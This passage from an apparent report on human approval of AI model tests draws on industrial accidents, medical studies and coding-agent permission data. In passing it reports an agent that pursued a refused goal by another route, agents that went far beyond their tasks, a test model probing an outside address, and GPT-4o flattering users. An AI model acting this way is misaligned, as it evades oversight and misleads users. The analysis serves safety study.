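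Sagan's shirking is close to what psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less responsible because others share the task. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists this diffusion as an objection to double-checking, along with added workload and vulnerability to distraction. In the laboratory, the engineer might skip a last look at the network because the supervisor will review the plan, while the supervisor assumes the engineer has already looked.

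In the earlier example, an engineer working alone leaves the machine online in 1 per cent of runs. If a highly dependent supervisor misses 55 per cent of those errors, requiring approval is worse than having no second check once shirking raises the engineer's own error rate above about 1.8 per cent, because 55 per cent of 1.8 is roughly 1. With an independent supervisor who misses 10 per cent, the engineer's error rate would have to reach 10 per cent to cancel the benefit. Sagan's argument therefore matters most where the second check is already weak. He reasoned from organisational theory and past cases, and gave no rate of shirking that a laboratory could use in this calculation.

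### Whether the approver can refuse

A supervisor may spot an error and approve the test anyway. Koyama and colleagues report that junior nurses sometimes do not correct a more senior nurse's mistake, and that observers saw this in the simulation with planted errors. A laboratory can expect the same if the approver is junior to the person who wants the test.

Blame can also discourage refusal. Htin describes social workers who use software to assess risks to children. They can be blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. A supervisor who refuses a sound test faces the consequences of the delay immediately, while the consequences of approving a bad test come later, if at all.

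Even a firm refusal may not stop anything if the laboratory has a rule requiring approval but no gate that enforces it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) calls a review "advisory" if the system can still proceed after someone has recorded a rejection.

An AI agent that is refused permission to run one command may still pursue the goal behind it. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests in a row. The agent carried on by another route, and the developer could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit the refusals were meant to set. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a backstop for this in *auto mode*, where a classifier replaces the human approver. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user.

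### Habituation and automation bias

Even a supervisor who has the facts, the time and the authority may stop using them. One cause is *habituation*, in which a response weakens as the same signal recurs. The longest record of it comes from computerised prescribing, where software warns a doctor about a dangerous drug combination or dose, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. The doctors are reviewing their own orders rather than a colleague's, so the studies are evidence about attention to repeated prompts, not about second opinions.

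Doctors override most medication warnings. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary care practices, they overrode 60 per cent of 24,849 warnings about drug interactions. In two Saudi hospitals, they overrode 95 per cent of 4.4 million warnings, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The inpatient software there produced 323 warnings for every 100 medicines ordered.

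Frequent warnings seem to make people more likely to override them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys or build up in the body when the kidneys work poorly. Prescribers who received no more than 20 such warnings in three years overrode 70 per cent on average, while those who received more overrode 90.5 per cent. Habituation could explain the difference, but prescribers who received more warnings may also have treated more patients for whom the warnings were irrelevant.

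Whether an override is a mistake depends on the warning. Reviewers judged only 29.4 per cent of 289 of the kidney overrides appropriate. For the American interaction warnings, they judged 68.2 per cent of 496 overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the doctors who overrode most. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found only 7.3 per cent of 382 warnings clinically relevant. That sample came from medicines whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the figure probably understates the relevance of warnings in general. But where 93 per cent of warnings are irrelevant, doctors are sensible to override most of them, and may then override the relevant 7 per cent out of habit.

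*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a guide robot away from a clearly marked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. A laboratory supervisor might likewise see "network: isolated" on a status page and not test the connection.

In the laboratory, both tendencies would let the test go ahead, even though doctors ignore the machine and the people in the fire obeyed it. A supervisor who is used to false alarms dismisses a warning, and one who trusts the status page believes it when it shows no problem.

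### Permission prompts for coding agents

Anthropic's figures show that users accept most of the permission prompts they get from an AI agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93 per cent, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97 per cent. Anthropic takes the 97 per cent figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

A reviewer's approval rate alone doesn't show what share of bad requests the reviewer catches. Suppose 3 per cent of an agent's requests are bad. A reviewer who rejects exactly those requests and one who rejects 3 per cent at random both approve 97 per cent, but the first catches every bad request and the second catches, on average, only 3 per cent of them. To tell the two reviewers apart, one has to know which requests were bad.

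In an Anthropic experiment, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

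The published counts also show that adding the testers' check to the classifier's would have helped little. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6 per cent. If the testers' successes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Six is a small count, but it suggests that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

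The 13.6 per cent figure may not hold for supervisors. The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own code at stake, and they may have taken a dangerous command for part of the test. Anthropic also ran the study in support of its own product. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and a model graded the harm. Even with these limitations, the testers' miss rate of 86 per cent is more than eight times the planning figure of 10 per cent.

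General carelessness is a poor explanation for such results. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than the rest, so knowing the danger was evidently not enough to make them look closely. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported, which if anything would lead people to overstate their care.

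*Let the Agent Do It?* instead interprets repeated approval as a sign of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, not growing trust. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. This may be less reckless than it sounds. Wu and colleagues note from usage data that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some of them have moved from approving each step to watching the work.

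### Laws that require a human overseer

Legislators have relied on human oversight of algorithms despite this evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person overseeing the algorithm. Green proposes that agencies show that their planned form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and submit that evidence to public review.

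Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

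The start date for the duties on high-risk systems has moved to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Neither date affects the 17:30 test, since the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

Htin objects that laws of this kind require an overseer to be present but don't ensure that she is capable. This objection only partly applies to Article 14, which addresses at least three of the four premises: what overseers can see and understand, whether they over-rely on the machine, and whether they can stop it. But awareness of a bias is a weak defence against it, as the example of the developers who knew about security incidents shows. The article also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors an overseer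 catches, which is the evidence Green wanted.

### What people catch that rules miss

The main argument for human approval is that it can catch problems nobody foresaw. A rule can block only what its author described, while a person who knows the purpose of a task can notice that an action doesn't fit it. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that stayed within their permitted folders but did far more than anyone had asked. An interlock on folder permissions would not have stopped them. In one AI incident, a software maintainer refused malicious code.

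Anthropic's classifier has trouble judging whether a user has consented to an action. In the company's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up" a piece of work, for example, does not authorise overwriting its history, and the person who made the request knows what she meant by it. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

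The other argument for approval is that the worst results come from frequent, uninformative prompts, and requests for approval can be rare and informative. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent puts to them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This shows that people read plans and are willing to send them back, but not that they catch more hazards this way, since a rejected plan may be poor rather than dangerous. ISMP similarly wants double-checks to be few and truly independent, and ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* explains that people who check their own work tend to see what they expect to see.

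Reducing the number of prompts is not enough, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was prompted to review every action. Another first set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in that group.

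The rules failed mostly because people declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved the overreach when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. The experiment is evidence against the idea that people who see fewer requests will automatically judge them better. It does not refute the case for rare approvals, because eleven prompts in one sitting are far more than one approval per evening.

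A supervisor who approves one test an evening should escape most of the habituation seen with coding agents. But almost every plan she reads is sound, so she gets little practice at finding faults and no feedback when she misses one. A laboratory could test her with the method Anthropic used on its testers. It would occasionally submit a plan with a known error, such as an open network route, with the launch disabled, and count how often she refuses. At one planted error a month, measuring a precise rate would take years, but if she approved the first three, that would already suggest she misses many errors.

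## What shift changes do to an approval

The supervisor in the 17:30 example approves the test based on what she knows at that moment. She may know that an engineer has unplugged the outside network cable and will watch the transcripts himself. Half an hour later, the evening team takes over. Her approval remains valid until 21:30, but the facts behind it may change before then, and the evening team may never have known them.

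The approval can lose its basis gradually. At 17:30 the log entry reads "approved until 21:30", but the day engineer has not written down that the cable has to stay unplugged and that the test should stop after 20 runs. At 17:50 he notices that the model has tried to reach an address outside the test. At 18:00 he tells the evening team what he remembers and thinks worth mentioning. At 19:00 someone plugs the cable back in to install an update, unaware that the approval depended on keeping it unplugged. The launch command still finds a valid approval on record, so the runs continue.

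Handovers can fail in at least four ways:

1. *Nobody mentions the bypass.* The evening team doesn't know that the classifier is off and uses the same set-up for other work.
2. *Somebody mentions the bypass without its conditions.* The evening team knows that the test is approved, but not that the cable has to stay unplugged.
3. *Each team thinks the bypass belongs to the other.* The day engineer expects the evening team to switch the classifier back on, and the evening team expects him to do it.
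4. *Somebody renews the approval without fresh judgement.* The test is unfinished at 21:30, so another supervisor extends it because her colleague has already approved it once.

A screen listing every disabled safeguard would prevent the first failure. It would help with the second only if someone had entered the condition about the cable, and with the third only if it showed one person's name beside each bypass. It would do little about the fourth, because the supervisor who extends the approval already knows the classifier is off.

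### Piper Alpha

Explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, on the night of 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarises his report, and Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018) reviews its lessons.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a mainly propane liquid that separates from natural gas. Pump B was running, and pump A was out of service for maintenance under a work permit. A second permit covered pump A's relief valve, which protects the equipment from excess pressure. Technicians had removed the valve for testing and almost certainly closed the open pipe with a metal plate. They had not finished by the end of the shift, and they suspended the permit until the next day rather than work overtime. Their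 supervisor returned the permit to the control room without telling the operators how far the job had got.

At the shift change, the outgoing staff discussed the work on the pump but not the missing valve, which neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log recorded. The permits for the pump and the valve did not refer to each other. According to Macleod and Richardson, suspended permits were kept in the safety office and sorted by trade rather than by location, so an operator looking up pump A there could still have missed the permit for its valve. The gap was also hard to see, because the valve belonged one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away.

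Pump B stopped at about 21:45 and would not restart. The night shift knew that pump A was out of service but that its maintenance had not begun, so it was reasonable to consider using it. Cullen concluded that the shift most likely tried to start pump A and that condensate leaked past the plate, which nobody had fully tightened or pressure-tested. A leak of as little as 30 kilograms could have caused the first explosion, at about 22:00. Cullen could not be more certain because most of the physical evidence sank and none of the platform's senior managers survived.

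Removing the valve was safe as long as pump A stayed off. The technicians who removed it knew this, but the operators who could start the pump did not know the valve was gone. This is the first of the four failures, and the night shift's partial knowledge made it worse. An operator who knew nothing about pump A might have asked why it was out of service, but these operators already had an explanation.

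Occidental, which ran the platform, had a procedure that should have prevented this by requiring maintenance staff and operators to meet, inspect the site and sign off permits together. But the operators were busy with their own handover at that hour, so maintenance staff got into the habit of signing permits and leaving them in the control room or the safety office. A laboratory that approves a test at 17:30 and changes shifts at 18:00 creates a similar conflict, because the same people must handle the approval and the handover at once.

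An accident that killed a contract worker on the platform in September 1987 had already exposed weaknesses in both the permit system and the handovers. The energy secretary confirmed to the British Parliament that the permit system had broken down in that accident and that a court had fined the company, Occidental (Hansard, 1990). The Center for Chemical Process Safety reports that the case led to no substantive improvement in the permit system.

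Staff on Piper Alpha kept renewing a bypass of the fire pumps' automatic start without reconsidering it. They switched the pumps to manual when divers were in the water because the suction could pull a diver towards the inlet. Other platforms did this only while divers were working close to the inlets. On Piper Alpha, diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time, although a 1983 audit had recommended ending the practice. A new crew that found the pumps on manual would have had little reason to question it. After the explosion, smoke and fire kept people from reaching the pumps to start them by hand.

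The handover explains at most how the first leak began, and most of the deaths had other causes. Burst gas pipelines fed the fire, and neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil for up to an hour. In the crew quarters, 81 people died while waiting for instructions that never came. Even working fire pumps might not have helped much, because tests that May had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the area where the fire was worst.

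### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower while restarting part of the plant. The night shift began the restart, stopped it and left the day shift to finish, although the written procedure covered only a restart without a break.

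An operator on the night shift filled the tower from a small control room near the equipment. He did not mark off the steps as he completed them, and he left about an hour before his shift ended, after speaking briefly with his supervisor and a colleague in the central control room. The log entry for the night read "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with". "Raff" is raffinate, the liquid in the tower, and to "pack" equipment is to fill it. Elsewhere the Board gives the entry as "Packed raff with raff". A reader could not tell from either version which equipment was full or what remained to be done.

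The colleague briefed the day operator shortly after 6:00 but could add little, because he had not filled the tower himself. The day operator took the entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were also full. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and had no handover with anyone from the night shift.

Responsibility for the restart was also unclear. People left a morning meeting understanding that it would not go ahead, because the storage tanks were thought to be full. Nobody told the crew, and the day supervisor announced that they would start. He left at 10:47 for a family emergency. The other supervisor on shift had little experience of the unit and was busy with another one, so nobody with the right experience was supervising when the tower overflowed.

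A better log entry might not have prevented the accident. The day operator could see that the gauge read 97 per cent, and he thought this was normal. He kept the outlet valve closed while liquid flowed in, partly because of a rushed instruction by phone and radio about where to send the product. The gauge measured only the bottom of the tower. Sixteen minutes before the explosion it showed about 8 feet of liquid, but the real level was 158 feet. A backup alarm had failed, and the glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for several years. The Board also blames fatigue, poor training and thin staffing. It counts the handover as one of two critical miscommunications that delayed sending the liquid to storage.

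Even an honest and complete handover can pass on a mistake unless the incoming team checks the equipment for itself. The backup alarm should have sounded while the night shift was filling the tower, but nobody noticed that it had not, so nobody could tell the day shift. The paperwork would not have helped, because a supervisor had initialled the alarm checks as complete after telling technicians to stop partway through them.

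### Handing over a lock

The technicians on Piper Alpha left no lock on pump A. Macleod and Richardson report that operators could restart it by restoring the power and reopening two valves from a panel beside the pump. If the technicians had padlocked the valves, the night shift would have had to find out who owned the padlock, and would probably have learned about the missing relief valve.

But locks also need a handover, because each lock is personal and a job that runs into the next shift could leave the machine locked by someone who has gone home. The shift-change clause of OSHA's lockout rule therefore requires specific procedures to keep the protection continuous, including an orderly transfer of locks or tags between outgoing and incoming workers. The simplest way is for the incoming worker to attach a lock before the outgoing worker removes the old one. If the old lock comes off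 first, the machine is unprotected until the new one is attached, so a replacement who arrives an hour late, as the supervisor at Texas City did, would leave it unprotected for an hour.

At a shift change, a forgotten approval is harder to notice than a forgotten lock. If a worker goes home without transferring his lock, the machine stays off, and the next shift soon notices because it can't work. If the day engineer goes home without mentioning that the classifier is off, the model keeps running, probably with fewer interruptions than usual, so nobody has a reason to look into it.

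A laboratory could copy the overlapping locks by keeping the day engineer responsible for the bypass until a named person on the evening team accepts responsibility for it. If nobody does so by 18:15, the day engineer would have to stop the test before leaving.

### What a structured handover achieves

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides a handover into three parts. Outgoing staff prepare what they need to pass on, the two groups exchange information, and incoming staff cross-check it as they take over responsibility. HSE recommends that they meet face to face, use both speech and writing, and cover what the incoming staff need to know. The exchange on Piper Alpha left out the valve, and all three parts were weak at Texas City.

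HSE also advises organisations to finish maintenance within one shift if possible, because most of the accidents it attributes to poor handovers involved planned maintenance. The risk of losing a condition grows with each shift change. If there is a 5 per cent chance of losing the instruction about the network cable at each handover, the chance of losing it over five handovers is about 23 per cent. The laboratory could avoid the 18:00 handover by starting the four-hour test at 13:00.

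This kind of advice was available before the Texas City explosion. *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) describes a programme to assess and improve handovers throughout a British oil refinery. Adamson worked at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that Grangemouth studied its own handovers and adopted a policy on them, but that BP's managers in Texas City did not appear to have learned from it.

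Hospitals provide strong evidence that structured handovers reduce harm. Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested a method called I-PASS in nine children's hospitals (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014). The name stands for what the doctor covers for each patient: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. The hospitals also trained their junior doctors and observed their handovers.

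The researchers compared 10,740 admissions before and after the change. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 injuries per 100 admissions. Handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

This was a before-and-after study without a randomly assigned comparison group, so other improvements over the same period could explain part of the result. A general change in the patients or in how reviewers counted injuries is a less likely explanation, because it would probably also have affected the harm that better care could not have prevented, which barely changed. The study can't show which part of the programme helped, and the effect was uneven, with errors falling significantly at six of the nine hospitals.

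The contingency plan and the repetition are probably the most useful parts of I-PASS for an AI test. The day engineer would tell the evening team what to do if the model tries an outside address, and the evening engineer would repeat the conditions of the approval. He should also run the connection test before he accepts the bypass, because repeating the conditions does not confirm that they are true.

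A shift change can even improve an approval, because the incoming supervisor has put no work into the test and may notice what her colleague overlooked. This works only if she judges the facts as they stand at 21:30 instead of relying on the earlier consent.

### The cost of a forgotten bypass

The approval in the example lapses at 21:30, but someone still has to switch the classifier back on. Suppose people forget to do this after 1 in 20 four-hour bypasses, and that a forgotten bypass lasts 84 extra hours on average. This is roughly what happens if a team leaves the classifier off at 21:30 on a Friday and someone discovers it at 09:30 on Tuesday. The mean time without the classifier is then

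4 + (1/20) × 84 = 8.2 hours.

The average bypass length has more than doubled, although 19 bypasses out of 20 end on time. About half of the hours without the classifier come after the approval has lapsed, when nobody is watching in the classifier's place. A manager who looked at a few cases would probably see only four-hour bypasses and conclude that the rule was working.

The table compares three ways to reduce the average. The second assumes that better handovers would reduce forgotten bypasses by 30 per cent, the same as the fall in preventable harm in the I-PASS study. This is only an illustration, since that study did not measure forgotten bypasses.

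| Change | Mean hours without the classifier |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2 |
| Better handovers, with 30 per cent fewer forgotten bypasses | 6.9 |
| Approvals of two hours instead of four | 6.2 |
| Forgotten bypasses found after 12 hours on average | 4.6 |

Finding forgotten bypasses sooner helps most because nearly all the excess comes from a few very long ones. If incoming teams looked for disabled safeguards every 12 hours, a forgotten bypass would last at most 24 extra hours on average, even if each search had only a 50% chance of finding it. The mean would then be no more than 5.2 hours. A mechanism that switched the classifier back on at 21:30 would remove all the excess if it worked every time.

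Forgotten bypasses also change the earlier comparison between interlocks and people. In that comparison, the interlock failed once in 100 demands and a highly dependent supervisor replaced it for 2 per cent of the time, which gave an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.021. Two per cent of a year is about 44 four-hour bypasses. If 1 in 20 bypasses lasts an extra 84 hours, the interlock is off for about 4 per cent of the year, and nothing replaces it for half of that time. The average probability of failure then doubles to about 0.042. This assumes that dangerous situations are as frequent in the forgotten hours as at other times. The figure is too high if the machine stands idle all weekend, and may be too low if another team starts using it on Saturday.

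### On-call rotations at AI companies

None of this evidence comes from AI companies, and the 1 in 20 figure is assumed, not measured. Many software companies use *on-call rotations*, in which engineers take turns responding to alerts, often from home. The basic weakness should carry over, since an engineer who comes on duty at 18:00 also has to rely on what colleagues wrote down or remembered. The size of the I-PASS effect may not carry over, because hospital doctors get plenty of practice handing over many patients every day, while an on-call engineer may rarely have to hand over a disabled safeguard.

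Software makes some of this easier. The night shift on Piper Alpha could not see a missing valve on the floor above, but an on-call engineer could request a list of every classifier that is switched off, wherever the machines are. The list has to come from the running system, because the approval records would have shown nothing unusual after 21:30 in the forgotten case. It also has to cover every place where someone can disable a safeguard.

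In other respects, an on-call engineer is worse off than a plant operator. The outgoing and incoming engineers may be in different time zones and may never speak, which rules out the face-to-face exchange that HSE recommends. An on-call engineer may also wait for an alert before looking at a system, and a disabled classifier sends no alerts about the material it would have blocked. The laboratory could set a separate alert to go off at 21:30 if the classifier is still off. This alert would go to whoever is on duty then, rather than to the day engineer who requested the approval.

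## What operational pressure does to an approval

If the supervisor refuses the 17:30 test, everyone involved can see that the evening team has nothing to run, the reserved machines stand idle, and a report due on Friday may be late. But if her refusal prevented a break-in at another company, nobody will know.

Experience will therefore tend to reassure her even if she approves everything. As in the earlier examples, say that 1 plan in 100 leaves the test machine online, and that the model reaches an outside system in 1 in 5 of those tests. That makes one break-in per 500 plans, or about one every two years on average if she approves one plan per working day.

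Pressure can also change her decision even when she judges the risk correctly. If a refusal would lose the laboratory one evening's work and a break-in would lose it 200 evenings, she should refuse any plan with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of a break-in. But if she takes all the blame for a delay and would take only a tenth of the blame for a break-in, her own threshold is 5 per cent. She would then approve a plan with a 3 per cent risk, which the laboratory should want her to refuse.

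A supervisor who is short of time misses errors. The consequences of refusing can also lead her to approve errors she has noticed. Giving her another hour would help only with the errors she misses.

### Drift towards the edge of safe operation

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how such decisions add up across an organisation. He describes work as a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Because managers push for efficiency and workers try to save effort, these variations tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

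In the laboratory, the supervisor might begin by reading every plan in full and running her own connection test. On a busy evening she skips the test, and nothing goes wrong. A month later she is reading only the summary, though she never decided to lower the standard.

Rasmussen argues that having several layers of defence makes this drift harder to notice, because breaching one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. The risk one person's shortcut adds also depends on the shortcuts other people take. If a network seal and a human watcher each fail independently on 1 demand in 10, both fail on 1 in 100. If shortcuts triple each rate to 3 in 10, both fail on 9 in 100, which is nine times as often.

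Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987, after it sailed with its bow doors open. People in different departments had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and berths, each trying to save money or time. None of them could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen concludes that if someone had removed the immediate cause, another cause would very likely have triggered the accident later.

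This makes him sceptical of some common remedies. A safety campaign counters the drift only while it lasts, and people tend to use up any extra safety margin as they adapt to it. He prefers to make the boundary explicit and give people practice in working near it. For the supervisor, an explicit boundary could be a written rule that no test starts unless the connection has been tested in the past hour.

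### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar drift in how people interpret evidence, which she called the *normalization of deviance*. A group sees a departure from what it expected, finds that no harm followed, and gradually starts to treat the departure as acceptable.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had first found a ring eroded by hot gas after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design did not allow for any erosion. They studied the damage and concluded that the ring had enough material to spare and that a second ring would back it up, so the flights continued. Each later flight that returned safely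 with damaged rings seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable.

The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers on the conference call challenged the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The NASA officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the dispute.

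Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening its engineers had to prove it was unsafe. A laboratory supervisor is in the same position if the engineer asks her "What makes you think the network is open?" when he should be showing her that it is closed.

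The commission criticised the pressure to keep up the flight schedule. In Vaughan's account, the managers followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Those procedures demanded quantitative evidence, and the engineers' case about temperature looked weak by that standard because gas had also leaked past a ring on a warm day. If she is right, urging the managers to resist pressure that evening would have come too late, because years of flying to a schedule had already shaped what they considered normal.

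The case looked weak partly because the discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. When the commission included the undamaged flights, the link to temperature was clear. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones.

### What accounts of disasters leave out

The theories of drift are open to a similar criticism, because they rest mainly on cases that ended badly. Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and Vaughan studied a launch that killed its crew. Supervisors elsewhere may refuse unsafe work every day under the same pressure, and no inquiry would record it. These accounts explain how approval can fail as a safeguard, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

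NASA often refused to launch. It had postponed this mission the day before, first because of a faulty hatch handle and then because of crosswinds. There was an agreed limit for crosswinds but none for the temperature of the joints, so the Thiokol engineers had to argue for a new limit on the eve of a launch. This is only one case, but it suggests that a supervisor will find it easier to enforce a limit everyone accepted in advance than to propose a new one under time pressure.

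Aviation offers rare data from ordinary operations on how often people stop when a limit says they should. Airline pilots are supposed to break off a landing and "go around" if the aircraft is not at the right speed and on the right path by a set height. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) that pilots go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Nearly all the others land safely, which is why continuing comes to feel normal. A written limit is therefore not enough on its own. However, these pilots are judging their own work with the runway in sight, so a supervisor who has no stake in finishing the test may enforce a limit more often than they do.

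### Doubts without numbers at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had to weigh its testers' unease against favourable measurements when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, in April 2025. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked the new version. But some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and they did not explicitly report *sycophancy*, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy.

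OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

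OpenAI calls the release "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the automated evaluations and the user trial. The testers could not block the release. A failed safety evaluation could stop a launch, but those evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had not made an odd personality a reason to stop one.

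As at NASA, the people with doubts had no measurement to support them. The resemblance is limited, because OpenAI mentions no deadline and the pressure it describes came from good results. OpenAI also does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about every update, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with such things as deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. The promise makes it easier to refuse a launch, but someone still has to decide how much an expert's unease should count against a favourable trial.

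### Putting time pressure into an estimate

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British ergonomist J. C. Williams developed in the 1980s, estimates how much a shortage of time raises a person's error rate. An analyst picks a *nominal error* probability for the type of task and adjusts it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

nominal error × [(multiplier − 1) × share of effect + 1].

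The multiplier is the most that a condition can raise the error rate. For a shortage of time to detect and correct errors, it is 11. The share of effect, between 0 and 1, is the analyst's judgement of how strongly the condition applies. For a routine, well-practised task, the nominal error is 0.02. If the supervisor is moderately rushed and the analyst chooses a share of 0.4, the result is

0.02 × [(11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1] = 0.02 × 5 = 0.1.

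Time pressure has raised the approver's error rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10. It doesn't change an interlock's failure rate, although people in a hurry may bypass the interlock.

The answer depends heavily on the type of task. The table applies the same formula to three of HEART's categories.

| Share of effect | Routine, well-practised task | Fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention | Complex task that needs a high level of understanding |
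|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no time pressure) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.99 | above 1 |

Confirming that a request names the right model is a routine task. Working out whether a firewall rule leaves a route open is closer to the complex task, so 0.1 would be a generous estimate for that part of her review. The last entry is too high to be a probability, so analysts would treat it as certain failure.

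HEART also has a multiplier of 2.5 for a conflict between immediate and long-term objectives. With a share of 0.4, it raises the rushed supervisor's error probability from 0.10 to 0.16. This is the closest the method comes to modelling the consequences of refusing. However, HEART was designed for people carrying out tasks, and may understate the effect on someone who has seen the problem and must decide whether to object.

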